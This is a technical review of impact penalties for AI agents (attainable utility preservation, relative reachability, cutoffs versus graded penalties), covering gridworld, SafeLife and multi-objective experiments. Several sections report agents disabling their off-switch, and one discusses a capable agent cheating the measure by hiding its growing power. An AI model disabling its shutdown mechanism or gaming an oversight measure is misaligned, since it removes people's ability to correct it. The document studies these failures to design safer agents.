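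The useful range of λ also depends on the other settings. With a low discount factor γ, the auxiliary values depended heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings, so the agent incurred a large penalty just for moving. The best γ in Options was about 0.996.

In Correction, the model-free agent left the off-switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at those values it had no reason to reach the goal anyway. A simplified example from the paper shows why. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, with a reward of 1 per step. At γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250, while doing nothing now is worth 249 because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. Dividing the difference of 1 by 249 and multiplying by λ = 0.67 gives a deduction of about 0.003. A version of AUP that planned nine steps ahead compared staying on with actually being shut down, and it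 left the switch alone at the same λ.

Turner and colleagues then changed other parts of the design while keeping λ at 0.67, except for relative reachability, where they used 0.2.

| Agent | Main difference from the planning version of AUP | Environments it failed |
|---|---|---|
| AUP with planning | none | none |
| Model-free AUP | doesn't look ahead | Correction |
| Decrease AUP | counts only losses | Correction |
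| Inaction AUP | baseline in which the agent never acted | Offset |
| Starting state AUP | starting state as baseline | Correction, Interference |
| Relative reachability | counts only lost reachability, with the never-acted baseline | Correction, Offset |
| Standard | no penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |

The full version of AUP passed all five tests at one weight, but its planning agent had a perfect model of each grid. The other versions failed some tests that they might pass at other settings. For example, Krakovna and colleagues report that relative reachability passes Offset without discounting.

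## Whether everyday effects are penalized in attainable utility preservation and relative reachability

An everyday effect is a small, ordinary change, such as a moved chair or a broken vase. Whether an impact penalty discourages such a change depends mainly on the penalty's slope at zero, which is how fast the deduction grows as impact first rises above zero. With R = 10, a linear penalty deducts 0.01 for an impact of 0.1, a quadratic penalty deducts 0.0001, and a step-function penalty deducts nothing if the impact is below its cutoff.

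Suppose that breaking a vase has an impact of 0.1, and that walking around it would reduce the agent's utility by 0.001. Under the linear penalty, the agent walks around the vase because doing so avoids a larger penalty of 0.01. Under the quadratic penalty or a cutoff, it breaks the vase. With the quadratic penalty, the agent would still take a detour that reduced its utility by less than 0.0001, but under a cutoff it wouldn't give up any utility to avoid the vase.

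The quadratic penalty would protect the vase only if R were below about 3.2. With R that small, plan B, which has an impact of 4 and which the agent chose at R = 10, scores worse than doing nothing. So a quadratic penalty strong enough to protect the vase also rules out larger plans that the designer may want.

The slope at zero determines whether the penalty protects the vase if the vase is the agent's only impact, or if the designer applies the penalty to each action separately. If the designer applies a quadratic penalty to the agent's total impact, the slope at the current total matters instead. For an agent that already has an impact of 4, breaking the vase adds 0.0081 to the penalty, so the agent takes the detour, but only because of its earlier, larger impact.

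### The same choice in statistics

Statisticians face a similar choice when they fit a model to data. Regularization penalizes large coefficients so that the model doesn't fit noise in the data too closely. L1 regularization penalizes the absolute value of each coefficient, and L2 regularization penalizes its square.

Suppose that, without a penalty, one coefficient would be estimated at 2 and another at 0.3. For each coefficient w, the statistician minimizes half the squared distance between w and that estimate, plus a penalty of 0.5·|w| under L1 or 0.25·w² under L2.

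| Value from the data alone | Value under L1 | Value under L2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |

L1 sets the small coefficient to exactly zero because, as w moves away from zero, the L1 penalty rises at a rate of 0.5 while the fit improves at a rate of only 0.3. The L2 penalty has a slope of zero at w = 0, so a small move always improves the fit by more than it raises the penalty. L2 therefore shrinks both coefficients by a third without setting either to zero. Similarly, a linear impact penalty removes every side effect that brings too little utility per unit of impact, while a quadratic penalty leaves a little of each. Statisticians sometimes add the two penalties together, and a designer could do the same with I/100 + (I/10)², which gives the vase a penalty of 0.0011, just enough to justify the detour.

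When Turner introduced AUP in 2018, he compared it to regularization. Just as a statistical model can fit its training data too closely, an agent can fit the world too closely to an incomplete goal. He left open whether substituting the right machine-learning terms would turn AUP's formula into a known regularization technique. The formula resembles L1 regularization because it adds up absolute changes and multiplies them by a constant.

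### The paint and the closet

In Turner's paint example, the agent can knock over a bucket, which paints a square and earns a utility of 1. It can also enter a closet through a one-way door, which earns no utility. Entering the closet makes two of the four auxiliary goals unattainable, while painting makes only one unattainable.

| Auxiliary goal | Attainable after doing nothing | After knocking over the paint | After entering the closet |
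|---|---|---|---|
| Square is painted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Square is unpainted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent is in the closet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent is outside the closet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average change** | | **1/4** | **1/2** |

At R = 0.5 (N = 1 and an ImpactUnit of 0.5), the penalty for painting takes away half of the highest score the agent could get, even though painting is the task. Changing only the penalty's shape gives the following scores.

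| Action | Linear, I/0.5 | Quadratic, (I/0.5)² | Cutoff at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knock over the paint | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Enter the closet | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |

The agent paints the square under all three penalty shapes. Shutting itself in the closet has an impact of exactly 0.5, which the cutoff allows, so under the cutoff the agent is indifferent between doing that and doing nothing. It is still indifferent after painting the square, because entering the closet then makes only one more goal unattainable, for an impact of 1/4, and the total impact is at most 0.5. Under either graded penalty, the agent stays out of the closet.

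The shape of the penalty matters more if the spilled paint is only a side effect. Suppose the agent earns its utility of 1 for something else, the bucket is in its way, and a detour would lower the utility to 0.70. Knocking over the bucket scores 0.50 under the linear penalty, so the agent takes the detour. It scores 0.75 under the quadratic penalty and 1.00 under the cutoff, so the agent spills the paint in both cases.

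### Which small effects each measure counts

A penalty that rises steeply from zero discourages an agent from breaking a vase only if the impact measure is above zero for a broken vase. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation differ in which small changes they count as impact.

RR ignores gains in reachability. Suppose an agent can reach eight of a building's ten rooms, then frees a jammed door that leads to the other two. If each room is one state and distance doesn't matter, RR measures the change as 0. Replacing RR's max with AUP's absolute value would give 0.2. AUP therefore discourages both small losses and small improvements that give the agent more options, such as repairing a tool.

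Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that a designer can choose between the two rules independently of the other design choices, and tested both rules with both measures in small gridworlds. In the conveyor-belt test, with a baseline in which the agent never acted, an agent under RR without discounting left the rescued vase alone when only losses counted. The rescue was reversible, so it incurred no penalty that the agent could later reduce. When gains counted as well, the agent put the vase back on the belt.

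In another of their gridworlds, the agent could disable its off-switch. With the same baseline, RR and AUP agents did so when the measure counted only losses, but not when it also counted gains. The experimenters picked the best of eight penalty weights for each combination, using a performance score hidden from the agent, so a badly chosen weight alone doesn't explain these failures.

Relative reachability penalizes reversible changes only if it uses discounting. Suppose a chair can stand in one of two places and takes ten steps to move back. The loss of reachability from moving it, averaged over the two arrangements, is 0 when the discount factor γ is 1 and about 0.048 when γ is 0.99. For a vase that is either intact or broken, the average loss from breaking it is 0.5 at both values of γ. With discounting, moving the chair therefore counts about a tenth as much as breaking the vase. A quadratic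 penalty would reduce that ratio to about a hundredth.

AUP also charges for reversible changes, but there is an upper limit. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, considered two states that the agent can always get between, in either direction, within k steps. For any goal with a reward between 0 and 1 per step, the attainable totals from the two states differ by at most

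(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.97 the largest possible total is about 33.3. If the agent can get from either state to the other in two steps, the two states' totals differ by at most 1.97, about 6% of that maximum. On this basis Turner and colleagues wrote that AUP in theory penalizes actions in proportion to how irreversible they are. The result only partly supports that claim, because it shows that an easily reversed action gets a small penalty but not that an irreversible one gets a large penalty.

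Under AUP, the auxiliary goals determine whether an irreversible action is penalized. If the designer had left out the two goals about the painted square, spilling the paint would have had an impact of 0. If the designer had instead added 96 goals that neither action affected, the impact would have been 1/100, and the deduction would have been 0.02 with R still at 0.5. Turner proved in 2018 that if the auxiliary goals include every computable goal, an action that changes the agent's ability to achieve its own goal also changes its ability to achieve some other goal. The proof doesn't establish a minimum size for that change and doesn't cover a broken vase that makes no difference to the agent's own goal.

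RR avoids this choice of goals by including every state, with equal weight. But Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that calculating reachability between all pairs of states is impractical beyond gridworlds. They suggested using a set of representative states, and weighting states by how much people value them, with weights learned from human feedback. Either change would make RR depend on the designer's choices too. For example, if none of the representative states contained an intact vase, RR would not penalize breaking one.

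### AUP in SafeLife

The early gridworlds had dozens of states and usually one possible side effect. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. Its presence alone can disturb a moving pattern, because no cell comes to life or dies in the eight squares around it. Wainwright and Eckersley thought that RR and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to environments this large.

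Turner and colleagues applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks the following year. In three "append" tasks the agent earned reward for creating grey cells in marked areas, and in a "prune" task it earned reward for removing red cells. The reward ignored green cells, which stood for things people would want the agent to leave alone. The experimenters scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of each episode with how they would have looked without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern added about 4 to the score.

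AUP requires an estimate of how well the agent could pursue its auxiliary goals. Learning this for many goals would have taken too long, so the experimenters used only one. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could pursue this reward. It spent the last 3.9 million learning its task with the AUP penalty, while the penalty's weight, λ, rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

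The comparison was with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone.

| Task | AUP's side effects relative to PPO | AUP's reward relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Append, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Append, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Append, with new yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Prune | about 75% | about the same |

AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks, though in the prune task it removed only a quarter of them. The result for the first task also varied between experiments. In a separate test of different settings, the same default version of AUP had just over half of PPO's side effects and 98% of its reward. The experimenters had tuned the settings on the first task alone, and in the main comparison they tested the agents in the same environments where the agents had trained.

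A penalty simpler than AUP deducted roughly the number of cells that differed from their starting state, so it discouraged every small change equally. In the prune task and the append task with more green cells, it protected more green cells than AUP did, but the agent earned less reward. In the task where new cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned nothing and wandered erratically. AUP adds only a small penalty when the agent moves a crate that it can put back later, which may explain why the AUP agent kept working.

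The AUP agent also stopped working when its penalty was too strong. It became more cautious at a final λ of 0.5 and stopped moving entirely at higher values. The linear penalty applied to even the smallest effects, so the penalty for ordinary movement could exceed the reward. Turner and colleagues explained that if λ is too large, the agent has no time to adjust what it has learned and avoids the penalty by doing nothing. They increased λ gradually so that the agent could learn the task first.

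They were surprised that one auxiliary goal was enough, and that four or eight goals gave poor results. A small gridworld in *Conservative Agency* had needed about five. They hypothesized that destroying a pattern makes many goals harder to achieve at once, so almost any single goal is enough to detect it. None of these experiments tried a quadratic penalty or a cutoff, so they don't show how much of the protection came from the penalty's slope at zero.

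### Whether small damage matters

Turner and Krakovna disagreed about whether an impact measure has to prevent everyday damage. When Turner introduced AUP, he described the aim as agents that do small bad things instead of big ones. In later posts he argued that researchers focused on vases because they were thinking about impact in the wrong way. On his account, something has an impact on people if it changes their ability to get what they want. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would have no impact in this sense, even though it would change the world enormously.

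Turner also conjectured that when an AI's goal differs from ours, catastrophe usually comes from the AI gaining power to achieve that goal. People who keep their power can recover from smaller losses, so he wanted to penalize gains in power. But he worried that a very capable agent could cheat a measure based on auxiliary goals. For example, it might build a machine that limited the agent whenever it pursued one of those goals, so its measured abilities stayed the same while its real power grew.

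His proposed solution was to use the agent's own reward as the only goal and to penalize only increases in its ability to earn that reward:

deduction = λ · max(V(act) − V(nothing), 0) / L

V(act) and V(nothing) are the future rewards the agent could expect to collect after acting and after doing nothing for one step. L is what the agent would lose overall by doing nothing for that step. If L is 0.5 and an action raises expected future reward by 0.4 compared with doing nothing, the deduction is 0.8λ. Breaking a vase usually doesn't raise expected future reward, so its measured impact is exactly zero, and no penalty shape can protect the vase, however steep the penalty's slope at zero.

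Krakovna objected that this version of AUP can't avoid side effects even in principle, which she considered essential for a good impact measure. If someone cares only about the green patterns in SafeLife and the agent permanently destroys them, it doesn't help that person that the agent hasn't gained power. Turner agreed that the new version would do badly in SafeLife and was unsuitable for such problems. He intended it for superintelligent systems, which he thought might avoid breaking vases anyway, as long as people had the power to punish them for it.

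Krakovna also argued that the damage the measure ignores can be large. Suppose an AI earns reward for designing new viruses in a laboratory. The measure would penalize it for reading biology textbooks, because that would make it better at its job. Letting a virus escape might kill most life on Earth without making the AI any better at designing viruses. The measure would ignore this for the same reason it ignores everyday damage, which is that the agent gains no power from it.

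Others doubted that an agent under this penalty could be useful. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, asked what it would mean to work towards curing cancer without becoming more able to cure cancer. Turner compared such an agent to a factory manager who has to make many paperclips this month without upgrading the machines. Shah replied that he couldn't tell whether repairing a broken machine or buying better steel would count as an upgrade. Turner conceded that these were good questions and put off a full answer. Krakovna expected the agent either to do nothing or simply to maximize its reward, depending on λ, and noted that the only published test was a gridworld with an off-switch.

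At the end of the series, Turner still gave a 65% chance that some version of AUP solves side effects for a very wide range of real tasks, for agents less capable than humans. He also gave a 65% chance that, for superhuman agents, penalizing gains in the agent's ability to achieve its own goal works better than penalizing gains in its ability to achieve other goals. His thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), covered both limiting impact and avoiding power-seeking.

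An impact measure that contains no information about human values may also be unable to distinguish a vase from a puff of air. Krakovna's main concern about impact measures in the real world was that heat, air currents and the positions of molecules would dominate them. An agent that couldn't perceive air molecules would ignore them, but it might also miss poisonous gas. She doubted that a useful measure could be entirely free of human values, but she didn't think it had to be, as long as designing the measure was easier than teaching the agent everything people care about.

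Turner answered that AUP doesn't measure the state of the world. Its goals can refer only to the agent's own observations, and many different goals require the same resources, so a large change in the agent's power should affect its ability to achieve most of them. This is a reason to expect AUP to detect a catastrophe, but a much weaker reason to expect it to detect a broken vase, which hardly affects anyone's resources.

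Changing the penalty's shape can't fix a measure that gives everyday effects and real damage the same score. Suppose an agent needs 1,000 ordinary movements to finish a task, and each disturbs the air with a measured impact of 0.1. Under a linear penalty of I/10, the total deduction is 10, so an agent whose utility is at most 1 does nothing. A quadratic penalty of (I/10)² on each action would deduct only 0.1 in total, and a cutoff on each action would deduct nothing, so the agent could work under either. But if breaking a vase also has a measured impact of 0.1, the quadratic penalty deducts almost nothing for it, and the cutoff deducts nothing. A penalty that stays at zero up to a threshold and then rises gradually would have the same problem.

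## Experiments that compare cutoffs and graded penalties

Few experiments have changed only the shape of an impact penalty. The tests of AUP in small grids and in SafeLife varied the penalty's weight but kept the penalty linear. The closest evidence comes from other gridworlds and from a two-step delivery game, in which some agents had a threshold and others had a graded penalty.

### The Box test

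Krakovna and colleagues ran one of their tests in the Box environment, a puzzle in which a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and each move costs 1. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, which is what the designer wants. Both pushes are irreversible in the strict sense. After pushing the box right, the agent can push it back, but the agent is then on the other side of the box, so the exact starting arrangement is not restored.

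The experiment compared relative reachability (RR) and attainable utility with unreachability, the simpler measure that counts one broken vase as much as a hundred:

UR(s; s′) = 1 − reach(s; s′)

where s is the current state and s′ the baseline state. Without discounting, and in a world without chance, UR is 0 if the agent can get back to the baseline state and 1 if it can't.

For each combination of measure and baseline, the agent learned by trial and error for 10,000 episodes and stopped exploring for the last 1,000. The experimenters tried penalty weights of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 and kept the one that performed best. They averaged the results over 20 runs and scaled them so that the safe route scored 1 and the corner scored 0. With all three baselines, RR and attainable utility scored close to 1, while unreachability scored 0, the same as no penalty.

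None of the eight weights could have made the agent choose the safe route. Both pushes have an unreachability of 1, so they incur the same penalty and the agent prefers the route with fewer moves. RR is higher for the corner because pushing the box there rules out every arrangement in which the box is somewhere else. As an invented example, suppose RR is 0.4 for the corner and 0.2 for the push to the right, the agent incurs the penalty once, and the safe route takes two more moves. Any weight above 10 then makes the safe route better. At a weight of 300, the penalty for the push to the right would be 60, which is more than the goal is worth, so the agent would stay put.

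The result counts against cutoffs only in a narrow sense, because the experiments kept the limit T at zero. In a world without chance, undiscounted unreachability is exactly a cutoff applied to undiscounted RR, with T at zero and a height M of 1. If the agent can return to the baseline state, it can also reach everything that was reachable from there, so RR is 0. If it can't return, it has lost at least the baseline state itself, so RR is above 0. Multiplying by the weight changes M, and the experimenters searched over eight values of M.

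A different cutoff on the same scale could have passed. With the invented figures, a limit of 0.3 penalizes the push into the corner but not the push to the right, so the agent takes the safe route as long as M outweighs two moves. At 0.1 both pushes incur M, and the agent uses the corner, as it did under unreachability. At 0.5 neither does, and the agent also uses the corner. The Box test therefore shows that a cutoff fails when every useful plan lies above the limit. It can't show a boundary incentive, because a limit of zero leaves no unpenalized impact for the agent to use up.

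The sushi restaurant produced the opposite result for a related reason. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent left the dish alone under only one of the three measures, unreachability. The belt makes the starting state unreachable whatever the agent does, so the penalty is at its maximum from the beginning and doesn't affect the agent's choices. The agent behaved well only because an agent with no penalty mostly behaves well in this environment too, with a score of 0.8.

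### Thresholds and curves in four gridworlds

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps task reward and impact as two separate numbers until the agent has to choose an action. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues used it to limit side effects in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021). One of their agents has a threshold on impact. It treats all actions within the threshold as equally good on impact and picks the one with the most task reward. If no action is within the threshold, it picks the one with the least impact.

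This rule is a hard cap below the limit, but above it the rule is stricter than the cutoffs discussed so far. An agent whose impact has reached 10.5 by bad luck doesn't switch to the catastrophic plan K, because when every option is over the limit, the agent tries only to keep impact low.

The tests took place in four gridworlds:

- **Breakable Bottles:** the agent delivers two bottles along a corridor. It may drop one on the way if it carries both at once, and a dropped bottle breaks.
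- **Unbreakable Bottles:** the same, except that the agent can pick up a dropped bottle.
- **Doors:** the agent can walk around in 10 moves, go through the doors in 6 and leave them open, or go through and close them behind it in 8.
- **Sokoban:** another box puzzle with a corner, in which the safe route is longer.

Vamplew and colleagues found that the threshold could balance task performance and impact well, but that an agent sometimes stopped doing anything useful while learning.

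Later experiments in the same four gridworlds compared the thresholded agent with several graded ones. The linear agent added task reward and impact reward. The quadratic agent subtracted the square of impact from task reward. A third agent, called "log-exponential" here, used the natural logarithm for gains and an exponential for losses, so an impact of I incurs a penalty of eᴵ − 1. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes and then ran for 100 more, and the experimenters repeated every condition 100 times. They scored the agents on a measure hidden from the agents, which, for example, deducted 50 points for each bottle left on the floor.

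| Final score | Breakable Bottles | Unbreakable Bottles | Doors | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded | 36.00 | 43.63 | 43 | 40 |
| Linear | 27.42 | 43.70 | 25 | −4 |
| Quadratic | 25.90 | 43.70 | 25 | −4 |
| Log-exponential | 36.00 | 43.64 | 43 | 4.36 |
| Linear, impact × 100 | 36.00 | 43.62 | 43 | 40 |
| Quadratic, impact × 10 | 36.00 | 43.65 | 43 | 40 |

When the experimenters multiplied the impact reward by 100, the linear agent matched the thresholded one almost exactly in all four environments (last two rows). The thresholded agent did better in the first four rows because its threshold was already tuned to these tasks, while the linear agent's weight was too small.

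The quadratic agent needed a factor of only 10, because squaring 10 gives 100. Linear and quadratic penalties hardly differ in these environments. In Doors and Sokoban, impact is either 0 or 1 (all doors closed or not, box moved or not), so squaring it changes nothing. During training, the two agents' average scores were nearly identical at the original scale: 1.48 and 1.43 in Breakable Bottles, −0.47 and −0.48 in Doors, −14.97 and −14.98 in Sokoban, and 28.76 and 28.71 in Unbreakable Bottles. The experimenters attributed the quadratic agent's poor results to environments that give a positive impact reward for undoing a change, which its formula wasn't built to handle. That may have contributed, but a weight that is too small also explains the linear agent's failures.

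The log-exponential agent's success in Breakable Bottles and Doors is also weaker evidence about penalty shape than it seems, because the agent's formula compresses the task reward. Earning 40 points instead of 50 reduces its objective by only 0.22 after the logarithm, while an impact of 1 reduces it by 1.72. For the linear agent, the same two reductions are 10 and 1. Over that range, the log-exponential formula makes impact almost 80 times as important relative to the task as the linear formula does, which is close to the factor of 100 that let the linear agent succeed. The log-exponential agent still failed most of the time in Sokoban. Its average score was 4.36, which means that about 19 runs in 100 were safe if every run ended in either the safe score of 40 or the unsafe score of −4.

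### Changing the units

The same experiments do cleanly test one prediction about shape, that a hard cap doesn't depend on the units of task reward. The cap should still fail if the units of impact change and the threshold isn't rescaled to match.

| Change | Thresholded: Breakable Bottles, Doors, Sokoban | Linear: Breakable Bottles, Doors, Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0, 43, 40 | 27.4, 25, −4 |
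| Task reward × 100 | 36.0, 43, 40 | 16.3, 25, −4 |
| Task reward × 0.01 | 36.0, 43, 40 | 36.0, 43, 40 |
| Impact × 100 | 36.0, 43, 40 | 36.0, 43, 40 |
| Impact × 0.01 | 17.3, 25, −4 | 26.4, 25, −4 |

The thresholded agent's score stayed the same across a ten-thousandfold range of task rewards. When the experimenters scaled measured impact down to a hundredth of its original value, the agent left the doors open and pushed the box into the corner, as it would if the limit were set far too high.

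For the linear agent, multiplying task reward by 100 should be equivalent to multiplying impact by 0.01. The two scores match in Doors and Sokoban, but in Breakable Bottles they are 16.3 and 26.4. Nothing in the design explains that gap, so moderate differences in Breakable Bottles deserve little weight.

Multiplying impact by 100 made the threshold stricter than necessary and also lowered the thresholded agent's score in Unbreakable Bottles from 43.63 to 37.80, although a dropped bottle there does no lasting harm. The linear agent's score barely fell.

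### Which agents learned faster

Scores during training also matter, because the mistakes an agent makes while learning in the real world have real consequences. During training, the log-exponential agent scored higher than the thresholded agent in Breakable Bottles (6.54 vs. 1.81), Doors (4.38 vs. 3.87) and Unbreakable Bottles (27.99 vs. 27.09), but far lower in Sokoban (−10.29 vs. 10.76).

In Breakable Bottles, the thresholded agent stalled in the way Vamplew and colleagues had described. Early in training an agent takes many random actions, so any attempt to deliver the bottles carries a high risk of breaking one. Every action that would finish the task then exceeds the impact limit, and the agent ignores task reward until it finds an action that doesn't. In some runs the thresholded agent's task score levelled off around episode 2,000 and caught up only around episode 4,000, as random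 actions became rarer. Under a graded penalty, task reward has some influence at every level of impact, so the agent can learn from it even while random actions are common.

To check whether smoothness was the cause, the experimenters rounded the log-exponential agent's inputs to make its curve more step-like. With impact rounded to the nearest 0.01, 1 and 100, the agent's scores during training in Breakable Bottles fell from 6.61 to 4.08 to 1.39. In Unbreakable Bottles they rose slightly, from 27.94 to 28.77 and then 28.72. In Doors they rose from 4.02 to 4.64, then fell to −1.02.

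The middle step, rounding to whole units, is the most informative. In Breakable Bottles the expected impact is often a fraction, because carrying two bottles only risks breaking one, so rounding to whole units discards the difference between a small risk and a moderate one. Rounding to the nearest 100 turns an impact of 1 into 0, which leaves the agent with no penalty. The experiment supports the idea that an agent learns faster when small changes in risk affect the penalty, at least in that one corridor. It is much weaker evidence that a well-placed threshold is worse than a graded penalty.

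### Noise next to a limit

An agent that has to estimate its impact can be wrong about which side of a limit it is on. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in Space Traders, a two-step game in which a ship takes a shipment from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. On each leg, the ship can take an indirect route, which is slow but safe, take a direct route, or teleport, which takes no time but fails 15% of the time.

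The agent had to finish as quickly as possible with a success rate of at least 0.88. That is a cap of 12% on the chance of failure. These are six of the nine possible plans:

| Plan (outward leg, return leg) | Chance of success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect, indirect | 1.00 | 22.0 |
| Indirect, direct | 0.90 | 19.9 |
| Direct, indirect | 0.90 | 14.5 |
| Teleport, indirect | 0.85 | 8.5 |
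| Direct, direct | 0.81 | 12.6 |
| Teleport, teleport | 0.72 | 0 |

The correct answer is to go out directly and return indirectly. The standard algorithm found it in 1 of 20 runs. In 13 runs it learned the reverse, which takes 5.4 units longer for the same risk.

At planet B, the direct route home succeeds 90% of the time, which is above the 0.88 cutoff, and it is faster than the indirect route, so the agent takes it. A direct trip out followed by a direct trip home would succeed only 81% of the time, so at planet A the agent has to go out indirectly. It therefore takes the riskier route on the return leg, where this saves 2.1 units of time, instead of on the outward leg, where it would save 7.5. Under a cap on total risk, an agent that decides one step at a time can take the risk where it saves less time.

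Ding and colleagues removed this problem by making the agent commit to a whole plan at the start. It then found the right plan in 14 of 20 runs. The six failures came from noise in the agent's running estimate of each plan's success rate, which moved 1% of the way toward each new outcome. For a plan that succeeds 90% of the time, this estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.02, which is also the plan's distance from the limit. A short run of good or bad luck can therefore admit a forbidden plan or rule out the right one. In one run, the agent briefly ranked the direct, direct plan as the best after several unlikely successes in a row.

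When the experimenters gradually shrank these updates to zero, the estimates settled and the agent found the right plan in all 20 runs. This fix requires listing every plan in advance, which is feasible with nine plans but not in any realistic environment.

With a graded penalty, a small error in an estimate can also change the agent's choice, but only between plans that score about the same. Ding and colleagues point out that a threshold removes this protection, an observation they credit to Vamplew and colleagues' 2021 paper on low-impact agents, among others. An error of 0.03 in the success rate of the "teleport, indirect" plan is enough to change it from forbidden to the agent's top choice.

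The game also gives a reason to prefer the threshold. Suppose a linear penalty deducts c points times the chance of failure. The agent teleports both ways if c is below about 67, teleports out and returns indirectly if c is between 67 and 90, and takes the completely safe plan if c is above 90. It never chooses the direct, indirect plan, for the same reason that the agent skipped the middle plan under a linear penalty in the four-plan example. With a quadratic penalty on the chance of failure, the agent does choose the direct, indirect plan for weights between 480 and 750.

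### Whether any agent could stop just below a limit

Space Traders is the only one of these experiments in which an agent could choose a plan just inside a limit when a much safer plan was available. In Doors and Sokoban, no plan has an impact between 0 and 1. In the bottle corridor, the agent either carries one bottle at a time, with no risk, or carries two and has roughly a 27% chance of dropping one over the three tiles in between.

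In Space Traders, the boundary incentive led the agent with reliable estimates to give up a plan that never fails for one that fails 10% of the time, just under the 12% limit, in all 20 runs. With noisier estimates, the same agent exceeded the limit in 3 runs and accidentally settled on the completely safe plan in 1. Better learning eliminated both outcomes. If serious harm had begun at a 5% chance of failure, the agent that learned best would have caused it in every run.

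Still, the experimenters had defined that plan as the right answer, so the experiment didn't test whether the agent would go closer to the limit than its designer wanted. The limit applied to failure rather than impact. The agent also had only nine plans to choose from, so it couldn't raise its risk slightly, from 10% to 11.9%. A direct test would need an impact measure with many intermediate values, a task in which more impact keeps earning more reward, and a point of real harm that differs from the limit the agent is given. It would also have to tune each shape with equal care, since the gridworld results changed so much with a factor of 100.

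### Tolerance margins in recent work

A preliminary search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no direct comparison of penalty shapes in deep reinforcement learning or for agents built on language models. Researchers still use free zones. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one kind that accepts every action whose value is above a fixed number and another that accepts every action within a certain slack of the best available.

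*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses the second kind. Its algorithm goes through the objectives in order of importance and, for each one, discards actions whose value is more than a margin δ below the best. In its worked example, the best value is 0 and δ is 0.3, so every action with a value of at least −0.3 is kept for the next objective. At the last objective, the margin is zero and the agent takes the best remaining action, so it still has an incentive to use up the margins on the earlier objectives.

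Applied to impact, a slack of 10 gives the same result as a hard cap at 10 in the five-plan table, because doing nothing has an impact of 0. The two differ once the agent has done some damage. If its impact has reached 10.5 and it can't undo that, the slack is measured from 10.5, so the limit rises to 20.5. K is still forbidden, but each overshoot raises the limit for the next decision.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* also suggests calculating the margin from the available options, for example as 10% of the range between the best and worst values. This would be risky for impact. In the five-plan table, impact ranges from 0 to 100, so the limit is 10 and the agent chooses C. Adding a sixth plan with an impact of 1,000 raises the limit to 100. The new plan exceeds that limit, but K is now within it, and the agent carries out K because it has the highest utility of the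 permitted plans.

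## Choosing a shape when the danger point is uncertain

A designer rarely knows the danger point, the level of impact at which serious harm begins. One way to handle this is to deduct the harm the designer expects at each level of impact. Suppose that harm is a single event, that it happens whenever impact exceeds the danger point, and that it causes a loss L in the same units as utility. The penalty is then

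f(I) = L · F(I)

where F(I) is the probability, in the designer's judgment, that the danger point lies below I.

If the designer is certain of the danger point, F jumps from 0 to 1 there, and the penalty is a cutoff of height L. If L is 1 and the danger point is equally likely to lie anywhere from 5 to 15, the penalty is a ramp that stays at zero up to an impact of 5, rises by 0.1 per unit, and levels off at 1 when the impact reaches 15.

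| Plan | Impact | Utility | Chance of harm | Score under the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| A, careful | 1 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.50 |
| B, thorough | 4 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.70 |
| C, extreme | 9 | 0.80 | 40% | 0.40 |
| K, catastrophic | 100 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.00 |

The agent chooses B. Under a hard cap at 10, the middle of the range, it would choose C, which is worth only 0.40 after subtracting the expected harm. Under the linear penalty I/10 it would choose A, which is worth 0.50.

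The ramp has a free zone, as a cutoff does, so plans A and B incur no deduction and small chores remain worth doing. As with a graded penalty, small misjudgments cause only small errors in the deduction. If the range should have been 4 to 14, the deduction for C is off by 0.10, whereas a cutoff on the wrong side of C would put it off by the whole loss of 1. Noise in outcomes also blurs a cutoff, but that blur shrinks as the agent gets better at prediction, while the ramp stays as wide as the designer's uncertainty.

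### The belief behind each shape

The same formula gives the belief that would justify each of the other shapes. The loss is 1 in every row.

| Where harm may begin | Expected harm at an impact of I | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly at 10 | 0 up to 10, then 1 | C |
| Anywhere from 0 to 10, equally likely | I/10 up to 10, then 1 | A |
| From 0 to 10, with the likelihood rising in proportion to impact | (I/10)² up to 10, then 1 | B |
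| Anywhere from 5 to 15, equally likely | the ramp | B |
| Bell curve around 10, standard deviation 3 | S-shaped curve | B |

A linear penalty suits a designer who thinks that even the first unit of impact might cause serious harm. A designer who is sure that small effects won't cause serious harm has no reason to penalize them, unless they cause some lesser harm.

The agent's choice depends on the width of the range as well as its middle. If the designer keeps the range centered on 10 but makes it narrower than about 8.75 to 11.25, the agent switches from B to C. An overconfident designer therefore gets a riskier plan, even if their best guess is correct.

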